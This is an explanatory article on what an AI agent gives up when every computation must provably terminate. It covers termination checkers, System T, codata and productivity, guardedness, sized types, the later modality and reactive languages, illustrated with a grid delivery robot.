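# What an AI agent loses when every computation it runs must provably terminate

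## What does it mean for every computation to provably terminate?

A total programming language accepts a program only if a machine can confirm that it finishes on every input. Agda, Rocq and Lean, which people use to write both mathematical proofs and software, are total by default. Python, C and most other everyday languages accept any loop, whether or not it ends. Researchers built total languages mainly to support proofs and clean reasoning about programs, but the same restriction can be applied to an AI agent. If every computation the agent runs must be guaranteed to finish, the agent can never hang in the middle of a decision. But it also can't run some programs, including some good ones.

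An agent here is anything that repeatedly receives an observation and returns an action, such as a thermostat or a program that trades shares. The agent's policy is the function that takes what it has observed so far and returns its next action. A total function returns a result for every input of its type, while a partial function may fail to return for some. A chess program that looks exactly six moves ahead computes a total function. A planner that tries every plan of length one, then of length two, and so on until some plan reaches the goal computes a partial function, because it runs forever if no plan works.

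An agent can keep running indefinitely under this requirement. A total language can treat the agent's endless cycle of observing and acting as codata, a possibly infinite structure that is read one piece at a time. Each reply must still arrive after finitely many steps.

*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) argues for programming this way, using "strong" to mean total. In an ordinary language, declaring that an expression e is an integer means only that if the evaluation of e finishes successfully, the result will be an integer. Even the rule e − e = 0 is unsafe, since e may never produce a value. In a total language, the declaration guarantees that e evaluates to an integer. Turner's discipline rules out crashes as well as infinite loops. Every basic operation must return a value, so 0/0 is 0 by convention, and a function that takes the first element of a list must also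 return something for the empty list.

Proof languages have a more pressing reason to require termination. In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. A function that only calls itself could have any type, so without a termination check it could prove any proposition. Lean's developers showed in a January 2024 guide that such a function would then prove 1 = 0.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

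Programmers cannot write whatever they like and rely on a tool to pick out the programs that finish, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such tool can exist. Suppose that a program H takes a program p and an input x, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. We can then write a second program D that takes a program p and runs H on p with p itself as the input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. Running D on its own text leads to a contradiction in either case. If D halts, then H output "yes", so D loops. If D loops, then H output "no", so D halts. Therefore H cannot exist.

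Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on the partial function a program computes and not on the program's text. The theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Returns 0 on every input" and "halts on every input" are both examples.

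Both theorems concern a tool that must be correct whether it answers yes or no, for programs in a language with no restrictions. They don't rule out a tool that makes only one kind of error. A programming language's termination checker is such a tool. It accepts a recursive definition (one in which a function calls itself) only if it finds, or the programmer supplies, a reason why the recursion finishes, so it rejects some programs that would have finished.

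### How a termination checker works

*A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion* (Abel and Altenkirch, 2001) gives two conditions for a definition to produce a total function. The cases must cover every input without overlapping, and the arguments of each recursive call must be smaller, under some ordering, than the arguments the function received. Termination checkers differ mostly in which orderings they can find.

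Structural recursion is the simplest kind of recursion that provably terminates. Proof languages build the number 3 by applying a successor operation to zero three times, and they define addition by recursion on its first argument. Zero plus m is m, and (the successor of n) plus m is the successor of (n plus m). Each recursive call removes one successor from the first argument, which has finitely many, so the recursion ends. Recursion on lists and trees works the same way, with each call receiving a part of the previous list or tree. A checker can verify termination from the text of the definition alone.

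The types must be restricted too. Turner's example is a type called silly, whose values each wrap a function from silly to numbers. A function f can take a wrapped function g and apply g to that same wrapped value. Applying f to the wrapped f then leads back to the same application forever, even though the definition of f never mentions f. Turner's discipline therefore bans types of this shape.

Proving that some functions terminate requires tracking two arguments at once. The classic example is Ackermann's function, A(m, n). When m is 0, it returns n + 1. When n is 0 but m is not, it returns A(m − 1, 1). Otherwise, it first computes A(m, n − 1), then calls itself again with m − 1 as the first argument and that result as the second.

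At every recursive call, either m falls, or m stays the same and n falls. Computer scientists call this lexicographic descent, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. When m falls, n can jump to an enormous value; A(4, 2) is roughly 2 to the power 65,536. The recursion must still end, because m can fall only finitely many times, and n, however large, can fall only finitely many times between falls of m.

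Recursion on a measure is the most general method in common use. A measure is a quantity that falls with each recursive call and cannot fall forever. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor shows why one might need it. The rule is that gcd(a, 0) = a, and otherwise gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a mod b), where a mod b is the remainder when b divides a. For 48 and 18:

gcd(48, 18) → gcd(18, 12) → gcd(12, 6) → gcd(6, 0) = 6

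The second argument runs 18, 12, 6, 0. It falls at every call because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, and it can't fall below zero because it is a natural number. The first argument also falls in this example, but it would make a bad measure because it can rise, as when gcd(18, 48) calls gcd(48, 18).

A checker limited to structural recursion rejects this definition of Euclid's algorithm because nothing in the text marks a mod b as a part of b. In 1995 Turner listed the algorithm as hard to express naturally under a purely structural rule. It now takes two extra lines in Lean. Velleman's *Well-founded recursion on Nat* (2026) gives a version that uses b as the measure, along with the library fact that a mod (n + 1) is less than n + 1.

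### What five languages require in 2026

Agda accepts a definition only if its checker can mechanically establish that it terminates. Agda's *Termination Checking* lists structural recursion and lexicographic descent as accepted forms, and its examples include Ackermann's function. The source documentation of Agda 2.6.1 traces the checker to Abel and Altenkirch's paper and to the size-change principle of Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, on which a program terminates if any endless chain of calls would have to shrink some value infinitely often. Programmers who need a decreasing measure to show termination usually pass the proof that it decreases as an extra argument and recurse on that proof. A TERMINATING annotation switches the check off for one definition, but Agda's safe mode forbids it.

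According to Lean's *Recursive Definitions*, when the programmer gives no hint, Lean tries each argument as a candidate for structural recursion and then looks for a measure that decreases with each recursive call. If both attempts fail, the programmer can name a measure with `termination_by` and use `decreasing_by` to prove that it decreases. The programmer can also skip the proof by marking the function `partial`. The function then compiles and runs as usual, but almost nothing about it can be proved in Lean's logic.

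Rocq, called Coq until 2025, requires any plain recursive definition to have an argument that shrinks structurally. For other recursive definitions, it has commands that take a measure and generate proof obligations for the programmer. Idris makes the guarantee optional. By default, its current version requires only that a function's cases cover every input, but the keyword "total" makes the compiler reject the function unless it can also verify that the function terminates. Dafny, a language for verifying imperative code, requires termination proofs for loops as well as recursion. The programmer writes a "decreases" clause, or lets Dafny guess one, and an automatic theorem prover checks that the quantity falls. A Dafny method marked "decreases *" may run forever.

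### Halting, provably halting, and passing the checker

Discussions of "provable termination" tend to conflate three requirements, each stricter than the one before. The first is that a program halts on every input. The second is that this can be proved in a fixed theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers). The third is that a particular checker accepts the program as written.

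For any consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed by a program, there is a program that halts on every input even though the theory can't prove that it does. Given n, this program checks the theory's first n proofs. If one of them proves 0 = 1, the program loops forever, and otherwise it returns 0. Since the theory is consistent, the program always halts. But if the theory could prove this, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

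The trouble here lies with the program, because the function it computes is the constant zero, which a one-line program also computes with an obvious termination proof. Logicians therefore call a function provably total in a theory if it has at least one program that the theory proves halts on every input. For any fixed theory, some computable total functions fail even that test.

A more common problem is that a checker can reject a function that provably terminates. Lean's manual gives the example of a function that counts down from n to zero, checking at each step whether n is zero. If the check is written with `==`, a Boolean comparison, Lean's automation fails to prove that n − 1 is less than n, and Lean rejects the definition. If it is written with `=`, which states the comparison as a proposition, the automation finds the proof and Lean accepts the definition. Acceptance therefore depends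 on the checker, the hints it is given and how the program is written, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that a program loops forever.

Nobody knows whether the Collatz function meets even the weakest demand. It takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, repeats this until it reaches 1, and returns the number of steps. From 12 the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is nine steps. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number reaches 1, which would make the function total.

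The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column of 26 November, described it as "Easy to state, hard to prove." Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹. In September, Lech Mazur released a Lean-checked proof, through the AI research site ProofAtlas, that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. This is progress on the conjecture, but it doesn't prove that the program terminates, because such a proof must cover every input. It is also unclear whether a proof exists. MathWorld cites results by Conway in 1972 and by Kurtz and Simon in 2007 that generalised versions of the problem are undecidable, but the 2007 proof doesn't carry over to the original.

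An agent whose policy called the Collatz function might well answer every time, but no sound checker could accept the call today. The current value can't serve as a decreasing measure because it rises at every odd number. The number of steps remaining would work, but it exists for every input only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

A guarantee of termination is only as reliable as the program that checks it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture on 25 July 2026, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The release note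 from Lean (2026) adds that the bug would have let a malicious program get any theorem past the kernel. Termination proofs go through the same kernel, so anyone with a proof of a false statement could have "proved" that a measure falls when it doesn't, and Lean would have accepted a function that loops forever.

### System T

The standard language for studying what total languages can and cannot do is System T, which is smaller than Lean and was introduced by Kurt Gödel in 1958. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* presents it as a language with natural numbers, functions and a single looping construct, the recursor. The programmer supplies a starting value and a step. On input 0 the recursor returns the starting value; on input n + 1 it applies the step to n and to the result for n. To double a number, for example, the starting value is 0 and the step is "add two", so on input 3 the recursor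 computes 0, 2, 4 and finally 6. The recursor can only count down, so every program that passes the type rules finishes, and System T needs no separate termination checker.

System T is stronger than it sounds because the recursor can produce functions as well as numbers. If the recursor could produce only numbers, System T could not define Ackermann's function, A(m, n). With functions, the recursion starts from the function that adds one. Each step takes a function f and returns the function that, given n, applies f to the number 1 n + 1 times. One step gives n + 2, two steps give 2n + 3, and m steps give A(m, n). In the same way, System T can express every function that is provably total in Peano arithmetic, and no others. This leaves out some computable functions, but a programmer is unlikely to come across one without looking for it.

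Gödel designed System T to show that arithmetic is consistent, by reducing that question to whether all System T programs terminate. Peano arithmetic can prove that each individual program halts, but it can't prove that all of them do, because it would then prove its own consistency. Proving termination for the whole language therefore requires a stronger theory than proving it for any single program.

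## Can an agent that never stops be written in a language where everything terminates?

Turner proposed that all programs should terminate, so he had to explain how anyone could write an operating system, which should run until somebody switches the machine off. A total agent raises the same problem, since even a thermostat should keep taking readings indefinitely. Setting a very large limit on how many times a loop can run only postpones the halt. The blog post *Data and Codata* (sigfpe, 2007) illustrates the difficulty with Bloop, a small language from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Bloop programmers must state in advance how many times each loop will run, so every program finishes and nobody can write an operating system in the language.

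Turner solved this by giving possibly endless structures their own kind of type, called codata, separate from finite data such as numbers, lists and trees. An operating system is then a function that turns a stream of requests into a stream of responses, both of them codata.

### Consuming data and producing codata

Recursion consumes data, so its arguments must shrink. Corecursion, which produces codata, has no such rule. The programmer specifies the next piece of the result and how to continue from there. One of Turner's examples is the stream of Fibonacci numbers:

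f(a, b) = a, followed by f(b, a + b)

Starting from f(0, 1), this yields 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The arguments grow, so no termination checker could find a measure that decreases. Turner's rule instead restricts the result, requiring each call to produce a piece of the stream before the function calls itself again.

Evaluating f(0, 1) still terminates. The computer returns 0 and a description of the rest, f(1, 1), and does no further work until another part of the program needs the second number. Turner counts an expression in this form as fully evaluated. The definition must be productive. *Diamonds are not forever* (Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg, 2020) calls a stream productive if each of its elements can always be computed in finite time. Checkers need separate rules to establish productivity.

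The two guarantees hold only if data and codata are kept separate. A function that adds up every number in a list finishes if the list is data, but it would run forever on the Fibonacci stream. Turner therefore bans ordinary recursion over codata. He also bans corecursion meant to produce data, because data must be finite.

In *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded*, a message to a programming mailing list, McBride (2007) answered the objection that operating systems aren't meant to terminate: "No, an operating system is supposed to remain responsive."

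### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels on a 10 by 10 grid. A cell is a pair (column, row), from (0, 0) in the south-west corner to (9, 9) in the north-east. At each step the robot observes which cell it is in and returns one of six actions: North, South, East, West, Transfer or Wait. Transfer loads a parcel at the depot and unloads it at the customer's address. The whole agent is short:

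```
codata Agent  =  Cell → Action × Agent

robot goal later cell  =
    (East,     robot goal later)    if cell is west of goal
    (West,     robot goal later)    if cell is east of goal
    (North,    robot goal later)    if cell is south of goal
    (South,    robot goal later)    if cell is north of goal
    (Transfer, robot later goal)    otherwise
```

The first line defines an agent as a function that takes a cell and returns an action paired with the next agent. "Robot goal later" is the agent heading first for the cell "goal" and then for the cell "later". The computer tries the five cases from top to bottom. When the robot reaches its goal, the last case swaps the two destinations, so the robot shuttles between them.

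Suppose the depot is at (0, 0), the customer is at (7, 3), and the robot is at (6, 3) with a parcel on board. The next three steps are:

| Step | Current agent | Observed cell | Action | Next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot (7, 3) (0, 0) | (6, 3) | East | robot (7, 3) (0, 0) |
| 2 | robot (7, 3) (0, 0) | (7, 3) | Transfer | robot (0, 0) (7, 3) |
| 3 | robot (0, 0) (7, 3) | (7, 3) | West | robot (0, 0) (7, 3) |

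If every move succeeds, a round trip takes 22 steps: ten moves and a transfer in each direction. The robot then starts again.

Each step terminates because it needs at most four comparisons. All five cases mention "robot" again, but the computer doesn't run the new robot at that point. It returns the new robot as the next agent, which does nothing until another observation arrives. The process as a whole has no end because the type includes no way to stop, so every agent returns another agent.

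If we declared Agent as data, it would have no values. A program has to build data in finitely many stages, but each agent would have to contain an earlier one, and there would be no first agent to start from. We could add a "stop" case, but then every agent would eventually have to stop. Setzer and Hancock, in *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory*, give this as their reason for using codata to model programs that interact with the world.

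The codata form doesn't reduce the range of policies an agent can follow. Any agent of this type determines a policy, which maps each sequence of observations to the last action the agent outputs when given them in order. Conversely, we can turn any policy written as a total function from observation histories to actions into an agent that stores the history, adds each new observation and applies the policy to the result. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) states the general fact for Moore machines, devices whose output depends only on their current state. Their possible behaviours correspond to the functions from finite sequences of inputs to outputs. A total agent therefore loses nothing by running forever, and any loss comes from the functions that are impossible to write in a total language.

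Viewed this way, two agents are the same if they give the same action for every sequence of observations. A second robot that works like the first, but also counts its steps and never uses the count, is therefore the same agent, even though its internal state differs from the first robot's at every step. We can prove such agents equal with Turner's principle of coinduction, by showing that they give the same action now and that the agents they return stand in the same relation.

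The robot's type has one advantage over Turner's function from request streams to response streams, because it prevents present output from depending on future input. The robot receives one observation at a time and must return an action before it gets the next. A function on streams could instead take requests in pairs and answer the second before the first. This is a legitimate productive function, but a user who waits for the first answer before sending the second request will wait forever. Bahr and colleagues call programs that depend on future input in this way non-causal.

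### Who runs the loop

The runtime, the software that executes the program, has to supply the loop that moves the robot, because the robot's definition doesn't contain one. In each round, the runtime reads the position sensor, passes the cell to the current agent, sends the action to the motors and keeps the returned agent for the next round. This loop can run forever without breaking the total language's rules because it is outside the language.

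Peter Hancock and Anton Setzer worked out this division in 2000. At the time, programs in type theory, the family of languages to which Agda belongs, took all their input at the start and returned one result. Hancock and Setzer pointed out in *Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory* that this doesn't suit the guidance system of an aeroplane. They described an interface by listing the commands a program may issue and the responses it may receive to each one. The command to read a line can return any string, while the command to write one returns only an acknowledgement. An interactive program then consists of a command and, for every possible response, the program to continue with.

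Running such a program requires an operation they called "execute", which computes the next command, carries it out in the real world and uses the response to select the next program. Execute is not a function in the language, and Setzer and Hancock later described this kind of interaction as "extra-mathematical".

The 2000 paper's first version of this division let programmers write loops with unrestricted recursion, and a computer that tried to simplify such a loop completely would never finish. That is a serious problem in these languages, because the type checker evaluates programs to compare types. The second version made the while-loop a basic building block that unfolds only when execute needs another command. After a finite time, each of the resulting "normalising I/O-programs" either issues its next command or stops, though it may issue infinitely many commands in all.

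In Hancock and Setzer's original scheme, the program issues a command and the world returns a response. The robot instead receives an input first and then acts. Setzer and Hancock's later paper covers both kinds of program, calling the first client-side and the second server-side. A server-side program takes a command from outside and returns a response along with the next program. The robot has this type, with cells as the commands and actions as the responses.

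Their version can express more than the type above, because the set of permitted responses may depend on the command. We could leave East out of the permitted actions whenever the observed cell is in column 9, and the type checker would then reject any agent that might drive off the eastern edge. The robot passes this test because it moves east only when its column is smaller than the goal's, which is at most 9. Setzer and Hancock also let the interface change with the history of the interaction, which would allow a rule that the robot may unload only when it is carrying something.

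Programmers have used this approach to write working software. *Interactive Programming in Agda* (Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer, 2016) presents a library for object-oriented programming in which an object takes a method call and returns a result and the next object. The robot would be an object with one method, "observe". Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer used the library to write a simple drawing program and a window in which a button moves a small spaceship. Both compile to ordinary executables.

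The endless loop sits in a library function called translateIO. One of the library's examples repeats each line the user types until the input ends, which may never happen. Agda accepts the example as codata. To run it, translateIO converts it into the native input and output operations of Haskell, the language Agda compiles the code into. Abel and colleagues had to mark translateIO as NON_TERMINATING because it follows the program through every interaction. They treat it as part of the compilation process, so a programmer writing an agent doesn't have to use the marker.

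The guarantee therefore covers the agent's answers but not the machinery that requests them. If the robot's position sensor fails and no more observations arrive, the robot stands still even though its program is productive. Setzer and Hancock note that client-side programs can likewise hang if the world never responds to a command.

### Productive agents that achieve nothing

An agent can satisfy the requirement without doing anything useful:

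```
idle cell  =  (Wait, idle)
```

This agent responds to every observation immediately, forever, but never delivers a parcel. Productivity also doesn't limit how long each move takes, so an agent that computed for a thousand years before each one would still be productive.

We need a separate proof that the delivery robot reaches its goal. We can prove this with a measure, the number of columns plus the number of rows between the robot and its goal. This distance is at most 18 on the grid and falls by one with every successful move, so the robot issues Transfer by its nineteenth answer.

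The proof assumes that each move is "successful", meaning that it changes the robot's cell as intended. Whether it does depends on the building. Suppose the robot is at (4, 0), its goal is (7, 3), and a locked door blocks the way to (5, 0). The robot observes (4, 0), answers East, observes (4, 0) again, and answers East again without end, even though nothing in its program has failed.

Weaker assumptions about failed moves give weaker guarantees. If a move can fail at most twice in a row, the robot may need three attempts for each unit of distance, so it issues Transfer by answer 55. If we assume only that no move fails forever, the robot still arrives eventually, but we can't say by when.

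*Programming Interfaces and Basic Topology* (Hancock and Hyvernat, 2009) makes the role of these assumptions precise by treating an interaction as a game between an Angel, who issues commands, and a Demon, who may return any response the interface permits. If the Angel's strategy is data, it must reach an exit after finitely many commands, whatever the Demon does, whereas a codata strategy may continue forever. The Angel can guarantee a goal if she has a data strategy whose every possible exit satisfies it.

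In the grid example, the robot's controller plays the Angel. If "you are still in the same cell" is always a permitted response to a move, the Demon can give it every time, and no strategy guarantees delivery unless the robot starts in the customer's cell. If the interface does not permit that response, walking to the customer is a winning strategy. Whether the proof can exist therefore depends on which responses are permitted, and someone has to check that they match what can happen in the actual building.

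A program can also reach an exit without succeeding. Hancock and Hyvernat's example of an interface is a cash machine, which may legitimately answer a withdrawal request with "Service Unavailable". A program that tries three times and then gives up is certain to finish, but its user may get no money.

Some languages can state in a type that a program will eventually succeed. Bahr and colleagues designed one, Lively RaTT, with separate types for an event that may happen and an event that must happen. A program of the first type may wait forever, but a program of the second type may wait only finitely many steps before the event. They proved that every program of the second type produces its event, even while it reads outside input.

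Programmers can always treat an event that must happen as one that may happen. The reverse requires a timeout, which guarantees either the event or a report that time ran out. The robot would need a timeout because it issues Transfer only after observing its goal cell, and no type can guarantee that observation. With a limit of 55 answers, for example, it would certainly either deliver the parcel or report failure.

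The same language can combine an endless process with finite tasks inside it. In one of Bahr and colleagues' examples, a server runs forever but must eventually respond to each request. They also give a type for fair streams, which draw on two sources and must keep returning to both. A scheduler that served one of two customers and ignored the other would be productive but would not fit this type. The type does allow a scheduler that makes one delivery to the first customer between visits to the second, then two, then three, and so on, so the second customer's waits can grow without limit.

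## How does a checker know that an endless program keeps responding?

Deciding exactly which programs are productive is at least as hard as deciding which programs halt. Take any program p, and define a stream whose second element is whatever p returns and whose other elements are all 1. The stream is productive only if p halts. Checkers therefore use rules that reject some productive programs, and researchers have spent three decades looking for rules that reject fewer.

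### The guardedness rule

The simplest rule looks only at the text of a definition. It relies on constructors, the operations that build one piece of a structure. For streams the constructor is "::", so 1 :: s is the stream that starts with 1 and continues with s. Under the guardedness rule, which Thierry Coquand proposed in 1993, every corecursive call must sit inside a constructor, with nothing but other constructors around it. A definition may still choose between several cases, as long as each case obeys the rule. Here are three definitions to try it on:

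```
ones               =  1 :: ones

filter p (x :: xs) =  x :: filter p xs    if x passes the test p
                      filter p xs         otherwise

nats               =  0 :: map (add 1) nats
```

The rule accepts "ones" because the call is directly inside "::". It also accepts the delivery robot because each of its five cases puts the next robot inside the pair that the agent returns.

The second case of "filter" calls the function again without producing anything first, so the rule rightly rejects the definition. If we filter an endless stream of zeros for values above five, the program discards zeros forever and never returns an element. A robot controller with the same flaw could read its position sensor over and over without ever sending the motors a command.

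The third definition is productive, but the rule rejects it too, because "map" stands between the constructor and the call. "Map" applies a function to every element of a stream, so each element of "nats" after the first is one more than the element before it, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule doesn't depend on what "map" does, and some functions in that position would make the definition unproductive. If we replaced "map (add 1)" with "tail", which drops the first element of a stream, the second element of the new stream would be defined as itself, and computing it would never end.

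Even the order of a function's arguments can determine whether a definition is productive. Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues (2016), in *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus*, give an example with a function "interleave", which takes elements alternately from two streams, and a stream "toggle", which alternates 1 and 0. The definition p = interleave toggle p is productive and yields the pattern of left and right creases made by folding a strip of paper repeatedly in the same direction. The definition q = interleave q toggle is not productive, because the first element of q depends on itself. Rocq's syntactic check rejects both definitions.

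Programmers can often get around a wrong rejection by rewriting the definition. For example, the function from(n) = n :: from(n + 1) obeys the rule, and from(0) is the same stream as "nats". But programmers lose the freedom to build streams out of library functions such as "map".

### Sized types

John Hughes, Lars Pareto and Amr Sabry introduced sized types in 1996 to check reactive programs. A stream's type includes a size, and a program can safely read i elements from a stream of size i. To show that a definition is productive, we assume that the stream has size i and show that the right-hand side has size i + 1. Starting from size 0, we can repeat this step to reach any size.

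The types of the library functions record how each one affects the size. The constructor "::" raises it by one, "map" leaves it unchanged and "tail" lowers it by one. If "nats" has size i, then map (add 1) nats also has size i, and putting 0 in front gives i + 1, so the checker accepts the definition. With "tail" in place of "map", the size drops to i − 1 and the 0 only brings it back to i, so the checker rejects the definition. It also rejects the definition with "filter", because "filter" may return no elements, however large i is.

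A finished stream has size ∞, and Agda's treatment of ∞ has caused trouble. Sizes can justify recursion only if no size can shrink forever. Agda treats ∞ as smaller than itself, which is convenient for endless streams but allows an endless descent from ∞ to ∞. Users found a way to turn this descent into a proof of a false statement. Since version 2.6.2, released in 2021, Agda's safe mode has rejected programs that use sized types, including the object library by Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer. The fault lies in Agda's version of sized types rather than the general idea, because Andreas Abel and Brigitte Pientka proved in 2013 that every program terminates in a smaller language with sized types.

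### The later modality

Hiroshi Nakano proposed a different method in 2000, in which types record when a value becomes available. The type ▷A, pronounced "later A", contains values of type A that arrive one step from now. A stream of numbers then consists of a number that is available now and a stream that is available later:

Stream = Number × ▷Stream

All recursion goes through one operation, "fix", whose type is

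(▷A → A) → A

To define a value of type A, the programmer supplies a function of type ▷A → A, which builds the value from a copy of itself that arrives one step later. (Read as a rule of logic, this has the form of Löb's theorem.) Without the ▷, the rule would have type (A → A) → A, and a programmer could pass in the function that returns its input unchanged and get a "value" of any type, which is really the loop x = x. The ▷ rules that function out because there is no general way to turn a ▷A into an A.

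We can now define "nats" by applying "fix" to a function that takes a delayed stream s and returns 0 :: map (add 1) s. The types work out as follows:

| Expression | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| s | ▷Stream | "fix" supplies only a delayed copy |
| map (add 1) | Stream → Stream | it needs one input element for each output element |
| map (add 1) s | ▷Stream | a function may act on a delayed value if its result is delayed too |
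| 0 :: map (add 1) s | Stream | "::" takes a number now and a stream later |

The whole function has type ▷Stream → Stream, as "fix" requires, so the checker accepts it. "Tail" has type Stream → ▷Stream. Applying it to s gives ▷▷Stream, a stream two steps away, which "::" does not accept. The types also distinguish the two paper-folding definitions. "Interleave" can have type Stream → ▷Stream → Stream because it needs its first argument immediately and its second only later. A stream may therefore refer to itself in the second position but not in the first.

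Clouston and colleagues proved that evaluation always terminates in their language, but its types reject some productive definitions. One defines the Thue–Morse sequence (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) with a helper function that replaces each 0 by 0, 1 and each 1 by 1, 0. The definition is productive only because the helper returns two elements for each one it reads, and ▷ is too coarse to express that. The programmer can fix this definition by writing out one more element by hand.

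### Clocks

The later modality on its own also excludes functions that look ahead. One example is "every other", which keeps every second element of a stream, starting with the first. Its second output is its third input, which arrives one step too late. Rejecting this function is correct for an agent that reads a live sensor, since the agent would have to act on a reading that doesn't exist yet. But the function is harmless on a stream that the program computes for itself, such as the prime numbers.

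Robert Atkey and Conor McBride dealt with this in 2013 by attaching each ▷ to a named clock, so that "later" means "after the next tick of this clock". If a definition works for every clock, it can't depend on anything that arrives with a particular clock's ticks, so all its elements are available at once and the programmer may remove the ▷.

Clouston and colleagues use a simpler version with one clock and a type ■A, for values of type A that are available in full now. A programmer may mark a value with ■ only if everything in its definition is also available in full, which rules out circular definitions. "Every other" takes a ■Stream as its input, so it can process the stream of primes but not a live stream of sensor readings.

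### Isabelle's extensible corecursion

Users of the proof assistant Isabelle can get much of the same freedom without writing sizes or clocks in their types. *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* (Blanchette, Popescu and Traytel, 2015) starts from a strict guardedness rule and lets the user extend it. An operation is called well behaved if it takes apart at most one constructor of its input to produce one constructor of output. Once a user proves that an operation is well behaved and registers it, corecursive calls may appear in its arguments.

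Adding two streams element by element is well behaved, for example, so Isabelle accepts this definition of the Fibonacci numbers:

fib = 0 :: ((1 :: fib) + fib)

"Tail" is not well behaved, because it must read two constructors before it can produce one. Neither is "every other", although Isabelle lets users define it. If they could also register it as well behaved, they could write s = 1 :: everyother s, which gets stuck after two elements because the third element is defined as itself.

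In a proof assistant, accepting such a mistake can make the logic inconsistent, which is worse than a program hanging. Blanchette and colleagues give the example of an innocent-looking definition that uses "tail" and implies that a certain stream equals itself with 1 added to every element.

Their method also allows a finite search before each new element, provided that the user proves the search ends. This makes it possible to generate the primes:

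```
primes(m, n)  =  n :: primes(m × n, n + 1)    if m and n share no factor above 1
                 primes(m, n + 1)             otherwise
```

When the program starts from primes(1, 2), m is always the product of the primes found so far. After 2 and 3, for instance, m is 6, so the program skips 4 and returns 5. The second case breaks the guardedness rule just as "filter" does, but it can't repeat forever when m and n are positive, because m × n + 1 shares no factor with m except 1. The search therefore stops there at the latest. Proofs like this are easy to get slightly wrong. Blanchette and colleagues adapted a published example that had overlooked the case m = 0, in which the search never ends if n starts above 1. They added a condition to cover it.

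A programmer could use the same pattern to let a controller search for an acceptable action before each reply, given a proof that the search always succeeds.

Isabelle even accepts a version of "filter" for sequences that may be finite or infinite. The definition first checks whether any remaining element passes the test and ends the sequence if none does. Isabelle's classical logic allows this check, but no program can carry it out for every infinite sequence, so the definition describes a mathematical function that an agent could not run.

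### Reactive languages

A productive agent may still fail after running for a month. It might have a space leak, where it keeps every observation until it runs out of memory, or a time leak, where it repeats more and more old work at each step and its replies get slower and slower. Several languages for reactive programs, which keep exchanging inputs and outputs with their environment, use versions of the later modality to prevent such failures.

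*Simply RaTT* (Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg, 2019) presents a language with a single global clock. At each tick, the program reads one input and returns one output. The paper proves that every program of the right type can do this for any number of ticks and is causal, meaning that it never depends on future input.

To rule out hidden space leaks, their machine keeps delayed computations and inputs in a "now" store and a "later" store. After each step, it deletes the whole "now" store, and the "later" store takes its place. The proof shows that no well-typed program tries to read deleted data. For example, given the inputs 2, 11 and 5, a program for running totals returns 2, 13 and 18, and carries only the latest total from one step to the next. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks a programmer writes deliberately, such as a list of every observation the agent has made.

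Simply RaTT rejects nats = 0 :: map (add 1) nats, this time because each step would take longer than the one before. On the machine that Bahr and colleagues describe, the program would compute each number by repeated addition starting from 0. The version that uses from(n) remembers the current number and does one addition per step. Simply RaTT also changes "filter" to return the special value "nothing" whenever an element fails the test, because the program must produce an output at every tick. A robot could translate "nothing" into Wait.

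A global clock is awkward for an agent whose inputs arrive at very different rates. If a robot's position sensor reports a hundred times a second and its doorbell rings twice a day, the code that handles the doorbell must run equally often, almost always with no input to process. Bahr and Møgelberg (2023) designed Async RaTT to avoid this. Each delayed value has its own clock, which is the set of input channels that can trigger it. The machine recomputes an output only when a channel in that output's clock delivers input. Async RaTT programs are also productive, causal and free of hidden space leaks.

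The type checker can also limit which inputs affect an output. If an output's definition passes the checker with only some of the input channels in scope, messages on the other channels will never trigger that output. For example, this could show that messages from a public network never trigger a robot's motors.

To guarantee its memory use, Async RaTT lets a program carry numbers from one time step to the next, but not ordinary functions or signals (values that change over time). Bahr (2025) writes in *Simple Modal Types for Functional Reactive Programming* that this makes some programs clumsy and others impossible. Async RaTT can't express "filter" or a general function that samples one signal whenever another updates. So a robot couldn't record a smoothed battery estimate, which is a computed signal, each time its position changed.

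Bahr's own language, Rizzo, from December 2025, can express both. A signal in Rizzo stores only its current value and the means of computing future ones, so old values don't build up in memory. Bahr proved productivity, causality and the absence of space leaks, and checked the proofs in Lean. Productivity here means only that the machine finishes processing each input, so an output may never change. For example, Rizzo allows a program to filter an endless run of zeros for values above five. The machine processes each zero in finite time, but the filtered signal never updates.

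Forgetting the past makes Rizzo programs harder to reason about. Suppose a program adds the first element of a signal to each element, and the inputs are 5, 6 and 7. With ordinary streams, the outputs would be 10, 11 and 12. In Rizzo they are 10, 12 and 14, because by the time the machine looks up the "first" element, the current value has replaced it. A programmer who wants the original 5 has to save it explicitly. Naming an expression's value can therefore change what a program does, although proofs about programs routinely rely on that step being harmless. Bahr leaves a logic for reasoning about such programs to future work.

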